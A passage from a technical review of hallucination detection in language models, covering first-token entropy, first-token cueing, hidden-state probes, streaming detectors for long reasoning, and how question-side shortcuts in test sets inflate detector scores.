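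As tested, the method also uses more candidate tokens than some commercial services provide. Gabriel and Wang always used 100, while OpenAI reports at most five for its recent models. Five may be enough when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, but that remains to be tested.

### Earlier studies of the first generated token

Before Gabriel and Wang, researchers usually measured the first generated token whether or not it belonged to the answer. Snyder and colleagues trained classifiers on the probabilities of this token and reported AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.72 across six models and four sets of questions. Classifiers trained on internal values mostly scored above 0.70 and reached 0.81 on questions about birthplaces.

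The first token was a line break in nearly all of these responses, so the probabilities showed how the model would start its text but little about which answer it would give. The internal values were more useful because the model had already processed the whole question by then, which means Snyder and colleagues were in effect predicting errors from the prompt.

A second early study, *Towards Improving Open-box Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2024), compared probes at the start and end of the answer. It tested Llama-7B and Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-7B trained to follow instructions. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all layers.

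| Model and dataset | Last prompt token | Last answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, TriviaQA | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Llama-7B, Natural Questions | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Llama-7B, StrategyQA | 0.508 | 0.630 |
| Alpaca-7B, TriviaQA | 0.599 | 0.846 |
| Alpaca-7B, Natural Questions | 0.652 | 0.857 |
| Alpaca-7B, StrategyQA | 0.674 | 0.815 |

Waiting for the full answer added little for Llama-7B on the two factual datasets, but about 0.2 for Alpaca-7B. Yeom and colleagues found the opposite pattern in newer models, where probes on the last prompt token worked better for instruction-tuned models than for their untuned versions. The format of the answers may explain the difference, because a model that opens with a full sentence takes more tokens to reach the answer. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

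### How much the first token determines

A signal at the first token could mean that the answer goes wrong there, or only that hard questions make a model uncertain from the start. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried to tell which by changing the first token and observing how the answer changed. They told 16 instruction-tuned models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, to give only the exact answer, so that the first generated token was also the first answer token.

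When Llama 3.1 8B answered TriviaQA questions, entropy was highest at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. The first token's entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens separated them much less well. This is what one would expect if the model selects a name at the first token and then spells it out.

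Across the 16 models and three sets of English questions, first-token entropy predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, scored lowest, and Llama 3.1 70B scored highest. But larger models did not always score higher. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.801 and the one with 72 billion scored 0.752.

The intervention, which Sok and colleagues call first-token cueing, starts the response with the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue. They excluded questions with single-token answers, since the cue would then be the whole answer. Across the 16 models, the cue corrected between 22 and 49 percent of each model's errors, and more than 40 percent for 13 of them. It also made some correct answers wrong, but far fewer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, made 4,628 errors on 12,253 questions. The cue corrected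 46 percent of those errors and made 5.5 percent of the model's correct answers wrong.

Sok and colleagues checked that the benefit came from the correct token rather than from just changing the opening. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. In the two Llama 3.1 models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. In the smaller model, the stock phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one point.

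The original probabilities also indicated which errors the cue could repair. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token before the cue | Repaired by the cue | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2–5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6–50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51–1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Below 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

In the top row, the model had already started with the correct token, so the cue changed nothing, and the 5.5 percent is presumably noise in the generation or marking. In the second row, the correct token was among the model's next choices, and supplying it fixed about two-thirds of the errors.

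### Does the cue give the answer away?

One objection is that giving the model the correct first token gives it a hint. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well guess Paris after hearing that the name starts with "P". A repaired error would then show only that the model can guess from a clue, not that it had the answer available and started badly.

The cue tends to repair errors on questions that the model can sometimes answer without a hint. Sok and colleagues had the two Llama 3.1 models reason in writing before answering, 16 times per question, with no hint. For the 8-billion-parameter model, at least one attempt was right for 77 percent of the errors that the cue had repaired, compared with 59 percent of all the model's errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62 and 47 percent.

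A more direct test is the crossed-cue control, which compares a correct opening with a wrong one that is equally informative. It works as follows:

1. Choose questions for which the correct first token is outside the model's own leading candidates, those that together hold 95 percent of the probability.
2. Pair questions that ask for the same type of answer, such as two questions about places.
3. Give each question its own correct first token in one run and its partner's first token in another.
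4. Compare cases in which the model originally gave the two tokens similar probabilities.

Suppose one question has the answer Paris and its partner has the answer London. Each question gets "P" as a cue in one run and "L" in the other. If the cue only narrowed the possibilities, the model should be equally confident in its continuation after either letter. Using every token once as a correct cue and once as a wrong one also cancels out the effect of tokens that have only one likely continuation.

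The four models tested changed their original answers about equally often after a correct cue and after a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did so in 74 and 78 percent of cases, respectively. A change of answer is therefore a poor indicator of whether the cue was correct. But the models continued the correct opening with lower entropy than the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Each model was tested on 1,485 to 2,845 questions, too many for luck to explain the difference.

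This only partly answers the objection. The models do carry some information that favours the correct opening, even when they would almost never have produced it. But a preference of 60 to 67 percent is modest, and the hint probably accounts for a good share of the repairs. The hint's wording also matters. In Russian and Arabic, where the first token is often a single letter, the hint helped much less than in English or Spanish.

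The cue also did not correct more than half of each model's errors. A wrong first token is an important source of errors in short answers, but it does not fully explain most of them.

### Restarting an answer

If a wrong first token leads to a wrong answer, a monitor that flags that token can either let the model continue or restart the answer. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) studied how easily an answer can recover once it has begun, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 61 prompts with 20 sampled completions each.

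For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two right and two wrong completions. For one of these prompts, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", three completions correctly named Naypyidaw and 17 named Yangon, the former capital. Since the prompt was identical each time, whether a completion was right or wrong depended only on the random choice of tokens.

Akarlar measured the difference between the next-token probabilities in right and wrong runs. The difference was zero before the first token, because the runs shared a prompt, and usually jumped right after it. The jump is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two different first tokens would lead to different probabilities for the next one, even if they didn't affect whether the answer was true.

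In the more informative experiment, Akarlar replaced the hidden state at one layer of a wrong run with the state from a right run, just after the first token, and let the model continue. Akarlar also did the reverse, putting a state from a wrong run into a right one.

| Swap | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Right run into wrong run (repair) | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Wrong run into right run (corruption) | 87.5% | 68.5% |

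Akarlar interprets the difference as a sign that a model can easily start on a wrong answer but has trouble recovering from it. Longer interventions seemed to help. Swapping the state at four successive tokens repaired 33.3 percent of wrong runs, compared with 12.5 percent for a single token.

Much of the asymmetry has a simpler explanation. When Akarlar sampled the test prompts again without any swap, only 10.4 percent of the completions were correct. On prompts like these, almost any disturbance that returns the model to its usual behaviour will produce a wrong or unusable answer. The corruption rate should therefore be compared with the usual rate of wrong answers, which could be far above 10.4 percent, but Akarlar did not make this comparison.

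The figures are also imprecise. Each comes from 24 trials on eight prompts, and Akarlar picked the best layers after seeing the results. Different parts of the paper give the repair rate for a single swap at layer 20 as 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 percent. The direction of the result is plausible, but one small model and so few trials are not enough to establish its size.

Sok and colleagues' results are better evidence for restarting. Every later token depends on the first, and replacing a wrong opening fixed up to half of the errors. But their cue came from the answer key, which a live service doesn't have.

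Running the model again is not much use. Greedy decoding would produce the same answer. Sampling would sometimes produce a different one, but on the Myanmar prompt the model would still answer Yangon about 85 percent of the time.

Sok and colleagues also tried to find a better opening without using the answer key. For each question, they used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 36 answers, one starting with each letter and digit. At least one answer was right for 64 percent of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest model probability raised accuracy only from 50.0 to 52.2 percent, slightly less than beam search did, a standard method that follows several likely continuations at once.

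The difficulty lay in choosing among the candidates. When the model's first letter was wrong, it continued the correct letter more confidently than the typical alternative 83 percent of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong choice only 40 percent of the time.

A restart therefore needs new information, such as a retrieved document or an answer from a different model. Written reasoning may also help, although someone still has to pick out the right attempt. The quality of the new information is critical, because giving the models a plausible but wrong opening made them less accurate than leaving them alone. An alarm at the first token is best used to trigger a check before the user sees any of the answer.

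### Preambles and longer answers

This approach requires the monitor to find the first answer token, which is easy when the model is told to give only the answer. But ordinary responses often begin by repeating the subject of the question, as in "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris". Gabriel and Wang's rule, which skips punctuation and stock openings, would select "The" here instead of "Paris".

A monitor that took the highest-entropy token as the start of the answer would usually pick the wrong token. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B and located the token where each one began to give the answer. Entropy averaged across responses peaked at that token, but in individual responses the peak fell on it only 20 percent of the time, and within one token of it 32 percent of the time.

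A correct first token can also begin a wrong answer. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, "Adam" is correct, and a confident score for it is justified. Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models and found that in 16 to 47 percent of each model's errors, at least 20 percent of the first-token probability was on tokens that could begin the right answer. This share of errors rose with model size. In about 80 percent of these cases, the model started with such a token and went wrong later.

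Part of this result may come from how the answers were marked. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it did not contain an accepted form of the reference answer, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.7 percent on a mixture of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Sok and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers, and the same Llama model scored 91 percent on TriviaQA and 54 percent on Natural Questions. A right answer that the stricter rule rejects would often start with the right token, so it would look like an error that begins late. In Sok and colleagues' data, only 7.4 percent of errors began with the first token of the reference answer.

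In a response with several facts, later errors have first tokens of their own, but a monitor has to keep reading to find them.

### Confident falsehoods

The most serious gap in this method is that it misses wrong answers whose first token has high probability. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* measured these errors using first-token probability, among other signals. The researchers selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked each one again after a short preface, such as a child asking for help with a school project. They kept the cases in which the model then answered wrongly. *HACK* calls such errors "certainty misalignment" when the model is highly certain.

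Between 10 and 40 percent of these wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For the untuned Mistral 7B, about a fifth had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and for the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had one of at least 0.9. A first token with a probability of 0.9 has a φ of at least 0.83, however the model distributes the remaining probability, so many of these errors would score as high on first-token confidence as a right answer.

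Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA recurred across two different prefaces more often than chance would predict. Of all the confident errors made under either preface, 27 percent appeared under both, compared with about 4 percent for random selections of errors.

It is unclear whether this problem gets worse in larger models. Yeom and colleagues examined errors in which the model produced a wrong first token even though tokens that begin the right answer had at least 20 percent of the probability. In instruction-tuned models, the average probability of the wrong token rose with model size, from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion for Qwen, and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In untuned models it stayed near 0.3. Yet Sok and colleagues found that first-token entropy predicted errors better for Llama 3.1 70B than for any smaller Llama model. Larger models may also be more confident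 when they are right, in which case entropy could still separate right answers from wrong ones on average, even though the models are more confident in their errors.

Benchmarks can hide how often detectors miss confident errors by mixing those errors with answers that already express doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separated the two and tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detectors flagged responses such as "I don't know" more often than confident wrong answers. If a benchmark marks those responses as errors, a detector gets credit for flagging them, even though the user can already see the doubt. As models learn to admit uncertainty, a larger share of their remaining errors will be confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from output probabilities.

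Kim and colleagues also sorted the confident errors by asking each question in about 30 wordings and with several decoding settings. Some errors disappeared under at least one variation, which suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge. For the errors that persisted under every variation, signals from inside the model were more informative than its output. A probe may therefore catch some mistakes that first-token confidence misses, but it will not catch all of them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found confident errors at the "right" end of their probe's scale.

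## How accuracy changes as more of the response is read

A monitor that keeps reading the response may catch some errors that both prompt-only probes and first-token confidence miss. Plotting AUROC against the amount of text read shows how much detection improves. One published curve starts near 0.5 and climbs steeply, while another starts at about 0.8 and climbs slowly. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the measurement.

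### Drawing the curve

To plot accuracy against the number of tokens read, a researcher labels complete responses right or wrong, cuts them all off after *k* tokens, and computes the AUROC of a detector that reads only the shortened versions. Repeating this for other values of *k* gives the rest of the curve. The labels always describe the complete responses, so a detector can score well at *k* = 5 by predicting errors that don't appear until token 29.

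The curve should start at *k* = 0, where the detector has only the prompt. Hidden states at later tokens also carry information about the prompt, so a high AUROC after ten tokens may depend very little on those tokens.

Some researchers measure the amount read as a percentage of the response. Five percent is 2 tokens of a 40-token response and 50 tokens of a 1,000-token one. Percentages put responses of different lengths on one scale, but a live monitor can't determine when it has reached 5 percent because the final length isn't known yet. Percentages can also reveal the final length to a detector. Receiving 50 tokens at the 5 percent mark indicates that the response is long, and wrong answers tend to be longer.

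Counting tokens raises another problem, because some responses end before token *k*. The researcher can either drop these responses or keep them in the comparison with their final scores. Suppose a model writes 100 responses of 8 tokens, 20 of them wrong, and 100 responses of 100 tokens, 60 of them wrong. A crude detector ignores the words and rates every unfinished response as riskier than every finished one.

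| Tokens read | AUROC if short responses stay in | AUROC if they drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

After 5 tokens every response is unfinished, so all the scores tie. After 20 tokens, if the short responses stay in, the detector ranks half of the pairs correctly and ties another 42 percent. The curve has risen by 0.21 although the detector uses none of the response's words. Dropping the short responses removes this effect but changes the mix of responses behind the curve, since 60 percent of those remaining are wrong, compared with 40 percent at the start. The cleanest solution is to draw the curve only for responses that reach a minimum length, so that every point covers the same responses.

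The researcher also has to choose between one detector for all lengths and a separate one for each. A detector trained only on whole responses may do badly on short openings because its training data included none. Separate detectors show more accurately how much information each opening contains, but a service would have to train and run several. A recurrent classifier, which reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, can handle any length, but the accuracy of its early scores still depends on how well it was trained on early text.

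### A curve that starts at chance

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, built a recurrent detector that tracks how the hidden states vary from token to token. It works in five steps:

1. After each generated token, take the hidden states from several layers and join them into one long vector.
2. Stack the vectors for the latest *N* tokens into a matrix, which acts as a sliding window over the response.
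3. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix's covariance, which measure how much the vectors spread along each of their main directions.
4. Summarise the eigenvalues in 22 numbers.
5. Feed these numbers to a small recurrent classifier, which updates its risk score.

One of the 22 numbers is the spectral entropy. It uses the same formula as the entropy of next-token probabilities, with each eigenvalue's share of the total in place of a probability. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 have shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent and an entropy of 0.92 bits. Eigenvalues of 4, 3 and 3 have a higher entropy, 1.57 bits, because they are more even. Another feature is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the second largest, which is 8 in the first example and 1.33 in the second. Another is the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a formula for the eigenvalues that pure noise would produce.

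The measurements only partly fit the theory that hidden states lose structure and start to resemble noise when a model hallucinates. Consistent with the theory, Ettori and colleagues found higher entropy and a smaller distance from noise in hallucinated responses. But the sum of the largest eigenvalues was also higher, and in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, a longer account of the method, Ettori (2026) treats a high sum as a sign of structure. Larger hidden states would also raise the sum, whatever their structure, because it is not measured as a share of the total.

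The tests used seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each writing up to 128 tokens per response. With the best type of recurrent classifier, the AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.941 and was 0.861 for LLaMa-3B. Ettori and colleagues then varied how many tokens the detector could read for LLaMa-3B. The AUROC starts near chance, rises steeply within the first few tokens and then flattens. The longer account extends this to other models and finds the largest gain between 8 and 16 tokens, with little improvement after about 32. Both works plot the curve but don't give its values, so the size of the gain at each length is unknown.

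The method itself produces at least part of this shape. After one token, the matrix has a single row and can have only one eigenvalue above zero. That eigenvalue's share is 100 percent and the spectral entropy is 0, whatever the model is writing. The features need several tokens before they can differ much between responses. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026), a summary of the same research, gives a window of 30 tokens for the main results. A window of that size would first fill at about the point where the curve levels off, so the rise may partly reflect the window filling.

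The labels are a more serious problem. Ettori and colleagues took passages from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and paired each with its own question and an unrelated one written by another model. They labeled answers to the matching questions as factual and answers to the unrelated questions as hallucinated, and used a larger language model to check the answers.

Suppose the passage is about the Eiffel Tower. The matching question asks who built it, and the unrelated one asks for the boiling point of mercury. These prompts differ before the model has written anything, so a detector could separate the two groups by responding to the mismatch between passage and question, without measuring whether the answer is true. The early rise in the curve may show only how many tokens the method needs to detect that mismatch.

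Another result from the same paper makes it more plausible that the prompts give the labels away. Ettori and colleagues also trained the detector to separate ordinary web questions from questions about European law. It scored 0.855 to 0.958 on this task, and for every model it scored higher than it did on hallucinations. The features therefore respond to the kind of prompt the model has received. A fairer test would use only questions that the passage can answer and compare the model's right answers with its wrong ones. Running a probe on the original prompts alone would also help, because a high score would confirm that they give the labels away.

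Ettori and colleagues conclude that the warning signs appear well before errors become explicit in the output. But their labels cover whole responses and don't mark where an error begins, so the curve can't show whether the signs or the error came first. A model that answers an unanswerable question may well go wrong in its first few words.

### A curve that starts high

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) used ordinary questions and had GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference answer, so their right and wrong answers come from the same kind of prompt. Their detector is a small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters. It reads the hidden states of all the question tokens at one layer and can also read those of the answer tokens. The table gives the AUROC from the question alone, then with the whole answer included.

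| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.821 → 0.890 | 0.873 → 0.940 | 0.839 → 0.888 |
| Natural Questions | 0.799 → 0.838 | 0.833 → 0.884 | 0.830 → 0.860 |
| WebQuestions | 0.808 → 0.828 | 0.840 → 0.877 | 0.796 → 0.831 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.712 → 0.779 | 0.822 → 0.871 | 0.747 → 0.759 |

Reading the answer improved detection in all twelve cases, by 0.01 to 0.07, with an average gain of 0.04. Singh and Miftakhova and Zaytsev found similar gains with other probes.

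To see where in the answer the gain comes from, Bhatnagar and colleagues plotted AUROC against the share of the answer read, using Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. They chose this dataset because its answers contain several steps of reasoning, whereas a TriviaQA answer is often a single token. AUROC rose steadily, but only by 0.049 between 5 percent and 100 percent of the answer, which equals the gap in the table between the question alone and the whole answer. If the curve ends at the table's 0.871, it starts at about 0.822, so reading the first 5 percent of the answer improved detection by essentially nothing over reading the question alone.

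This curve may understate accuracy early in the response. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained one detector on questions with complete answers and then tested it on partial ones, so the short openings were unlike its training data. A detector trained on openings might do better on them. The curve also uses the percentage of the response read, so it doesn't show how many tokens a service should wait for.

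The absolute scores in the table, however, are probably too high, because Bhatnagar and colleagues reported the layer that worked best for each combination of model, dataset and input. Picking the best of about 30 layers favours lucky results. The gain from reading the answer is more reliable, because the question-only and full-answer detectors both had this advantage.

In a separate test of transfer, they fixed the layer in advance, trained the detector for Qwen on one dataset and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone and between 0.75 and 0.93 from the question and answer together. Most prompt-only probes have transferred less well, but all four datasets here mainly test knowledge, and none consists of arithmetic or code.

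The two curves start so far apart mainly because the detectors receive different information. The DRIFT detector starts with the full hidden states of every question token, which is more than most prompt-only probes use. EigenTrack starts with a few numbers about the spread of the generated tokens' hidden states. Those numbers leave out the direction of each hidden state, which is what a linear probe measures. The model's internals may therefore contain a warning even when a detector's accuracy starts near 0.5. Snyder and colleagues found such a warning in the internal values at the first generated token.

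The two curves also have different horizontal axes. In a 200-token answer, the first point on the DRIFT curve already includes ten tokens, which would fall in the steep part of EigenTrack's curve. The DRIFT curve is the better guide to how much a monitor would gain from reading more of the answer to a factual question, because its labels record whether the answer was right. It suggests that most of the available signal is present before the answer begins and that the rest appears slowly as the answer is generated.

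### Reading the right token

Detectors that combine everything they have read typically become steadily more accurate as they read more of the response. Many probes read only one hidden state, and their accuracy can depend more on which token that state comes from than on how much text precedes it.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* tested linear probes at every position in free-form responses. For Mistral 7B Instruct, detection was good immediately after the prompt, got worse as the response went on, peaked at the exact answer tokens and partly recovered towards the end. The table gives the AUROC at three positions.

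| Model and dataset | End of question | Last exact answer token | Last response token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe that read the whole response did worse than one that read only the question. A likely explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that a hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token, and by the end of a response that token often has little to do with the answer.

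Probing the last exact answer token also gave better results than probing the first. A monitor that reads only the first answer token, like Gabriel and Wang's, therefore acts slightly before the best moment for a probe. But finding the exact answer is difficult in a live service. The researchers had a language model pick out the answer from each finished response, and a monitor would have to do this while the response was still being generated.

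In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reading the hidden state at the end of the first sentence, which a live monitor can do easily. A short program finds the first full stop, ignoring those in decimals, abbreviations and initials. Reading at this position instead of at the last generated token raised the average AUROC across five question-answering datasets from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral 7B.

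The two models differ because they end their answers differently. Wang and colleagues asked for brief answers and capped them at 30 tokens. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were often the same. Llama often kept writing until it reached the cap. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, it named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. On another question, it first answered "No" but ended with "yes".

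Most of Llama's improvement therefore comes from removing text that it should not have written. The cut also helped methods that do not use hidden states. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, improved from an average of 0.531 to 0.749 on Llama. A service whose model stops properly should expect a gain closer to Mistral's 0.016. Reading only to the end of the first sentence also misses any claims that come later in the response.

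A detector can also combine several positions. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, HaluProbe, with five options: the first token, the last token, all tokens combined, each token separately, and overlapping windows of several tokens. Its example is the response "The capital of France is Berlin, located besides Mississippi river." The first token, "The", comes before any claim. The last word belongs to the second error, so a detector that reads only that word may miss the first error, "Berlin". Averaging all the tokens mixes "Berlin" with words such as "of" and "is".

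Checking each token or window separately avoids this dilution, because one flagged part is enough to flag the whole response. But the response's risk score is then the highest score so far, which can rise as the detector reads on but never fall. A long correct response has more chances to get a high score than a short one, so accuracy can fall as the detector reads more.

In *LAFaCT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) select the important tokens automatically. They train a classifier on the hidden state of the last response token and trace its output back to the tokens that influenced it most. A second classifier reads only those tokens. They compare this method with published detectors that read other parts of the text. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the GSM8K maths problems and MedQuAD, a set of medical questions.

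| Tokens the detector reads | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.859 | 0.777 | 0.727 |
| Last response token | 0.831 | 0.802 | 0.766 |
| All tokens | 0.811 | 0.774 | 0.758 |
| Selected tokens | 0.858 | 0.871 | 0.815 |

The detectors differ in design as well as in what they read, so small differences between rows mean little, and differences between datasets are more informative. On TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long, the detector that read the last prompt token did as well as any. On GSM8K and MedQuAD, where responses average more than 100 tokens, the detector that read selected tokens had an AUROC about 0.09 higher than the one that read the last prompt token. Reading all the tokens without selection gave no improvement on GSM8K.

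These figures describe what a finished response contains. In its present form, LAFaCT can't run early, because it traces influence back from the last token and its second classifier reads the selected tokens in both directions.

### Errors and corrections in long reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues' prompt-only linear probes became less accurate as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased. Reading the reasoning as it appears should help, but a model can correct a mistake along the way, so an error in the reasoning doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

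*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* deals with this by making two judgements after every step, where a step is one sentence. The step judgement is whether the current sentence introduces an error. The prefix judgement is whether the reasoning as a whole is on a wrong track at that point. In an invented example of how they can differ, the question is how many years passed between the opening of the Eiffel Tower and the 1900 Paris Olympics.

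| Step | New error? | On a wrong track? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tower opened in 1887. | yes | yes |
| 2. The Olympics took place in 1900. | no | yes |
| 3. 1900 minus 1887 is 13. | no | yes |
| 4. But construction began in 1887, and the tower opened in 1889. | no | no |
| 5. 1900 minus 1889 is 11, so the answer is 11 years. | no | no |

A detector that judged each sentence separately would not flag steps 2 and 3, even though the model was heading for a wrong answer. A detector that could never remove a flag would still be flagging the response at step 5, when the answer is right.

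The researchers collected about 8,200 usable chains of reasoning, averaging 18 to 32 steps, from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned both kinds of label. Depending on the model, at least 14 to 20 percent of all steps contained no new error but continued reasoning that had already gone wrong.

To judge each step, a probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states in the current sentence, with the last token counting about 2.7 times as much as the first. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaging over the whole chain instead lowered the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.823. After twenty sentences of equal length, the newest makes up only 5 percent of the whole-chain average, so a new error barely changes it.

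A second probe makes the prefix judgement from the same weighted average and the step score. Its training includes a penalty for ignoring strong evidence from the current step:

penalty = max(0, s − p)² · s²

Here s is the step score and p is the prefix score. If s is 0.9 and p is 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 × 0.81, or about 0.29. If s is 0.4 and p is 0.1, the penalty is only about 0.014, so low step scores have little influence. There is no penalty when p is higher than s, so the prefix score can stay high while the model builds correct-looking steps on an earlier mistake. Training also gives extra weight to the last step, where the prefix score should reflect whether the final answer is correct.

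| AUROC or share | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Reasoning so far, over all steps | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Whole chain, judged at the last step | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.922 |
| Share of final answers that were wrong | 73% | 67% | 48% |

For Llama, the AUROC was much lower for whole chains than for the reasoning so far. The position of a step probably explains some of the gap. Reasoning usually starts on the right track and goes wrong later, so a probe can separate many steps just by estimating how far along they are. This doesn't help with whole chains, which are all judged at their last step. The study also reports 78 percent accuracy in classifying Llama's complete chains, but labeling every chain as wrong would have been about 73 percent accurate. The result is much stronger for DeepSeek, the only one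 of the three models trained specifically for long reasoning.

The step probe's AUROC on Llama's chains fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the chain to 0.82 in the last. Yet its recall of wrong steps at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose from about a third to more than 80 percent. The probe probably gave all late steps higher scores, so more errors crossed the threshold even though it was worse at ranking wrong steps above right ones. A monitor with that threshold would miss about two-thirds of the errors early in the reasoning, where stopping would save the most computation.

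The labelling method limits how far these results apply to live monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told whether the final answer was right before it labelled the steps. If the answer was wrong, it had to find the point where the reasoning went off track and mark the chain as still wrong at the end. If the answer was right, it had to mark the chain as on track at the end. Two chains with the same first five sentences could therefore receive different labels for those sentences because of what came later, which isn't available to a live monitor.

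The researchers also discarded chains in which the prefix label changed suddenly after a long stretch, with no step that justified the change. This removed labelling mistakes but may also have removed cases in which a model reached the right answer by luck. Human experts who checked a 5 percent sample agreed with more than 96 percent of the labels.

Corrections were harder to track than errors. In the example chains, the prefix score jumped soon after a mistake but returned to a low level only after several correct steps. When a correction failed, the score correctly stayed high. A monitor that stopped the model at the first alarm would cut off chains that the model was about to correct. If the monitor let the model continue, it would keep flagging some chains for several sentences after the mistake had been fixed.

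## Checking that the early signal does not come from the test set

In Bhatnagar and colleagues' experiments, most of the warning signal was present before the model started its answer. A signal that early may reflect what the model knows, but it may also come from the test set. Models get some topics wrong more often than others, and they make more mistakes about obscure names. A dataset's creators may also have produced its wrong answers differently from its right ones. A detector that picks up any of these patterns can score well at the first token without measuring anything about the answer in progress.

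### A detector that uses only the topic

Suppose a test set has 100 questions about films and 100 about geography. A model gets 80 of the film questions and 20 of the geography questions wrong. A detector ignores everything but the topic and gives every film question a higher risk than every geography question. With 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, there are 10,000 pairs to compare:

| Wrong answer about | Right answer about | Pairs | Order |
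|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Geography | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | correct |
| Films | Films | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tie |
| Geography | Geography | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | tie |
| Geography | Films | 20 × 20 = 400 | wrong |

Ties count half, so the detector's AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80, slightly higher than that of first-token confidence on TriviaQA for each of Gabriel and Wang's three models. But within either topic, the detector's AUROC is 0.5, so it would not help a website about films detect hallucinations.

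A detector that recognizes only the topic can still be useful if a service's users ask the same mix of questions as the test set. Flagging every film question would catch 80 percent of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. Relying on the topic becomes a problem when the topics change, or when a team builds a monitor that reads hidden states and it detects only the topic.

### What the question gives away

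Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how much of a detector's score the question alone can explain. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask Llama 3 8B each question and mark its answer right or wrong.
2. Train a small network to predict the mark from Llama's hidden state at the position where the answer begins.
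3. Feed only the question to a separate text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which turns it into a list of numbers.
4. Train the same kind of network to predict Llama's marks from those numbers.
5. Subtract the AUROC in step 4 from the AUROC in step 2.

The embedding model is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama, so its score should reflect only the question. Seo and colleagues call this score the Approximate Question-side Effect. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

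They traced part of this effect to flaws in the datasets. One question in ParaRel, a collection of facts phrased as simple questions, is about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. The only accepted answer is "physics", although he was also a mathematician. Correct answers to such questions often count as errors, so a classifier can score well by predicting an error for every question about someone's field. Accuracy also varied with the format of the question. On the Mintaka dataset, Llama answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 40 percent of those with numerical answers.

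Seo and colleagues then made harder versions of four datasets. For some they trained and tested on different topics, and for others they removed the question types that are easy to guess.

| Dataset | Question only | Hidden-state probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
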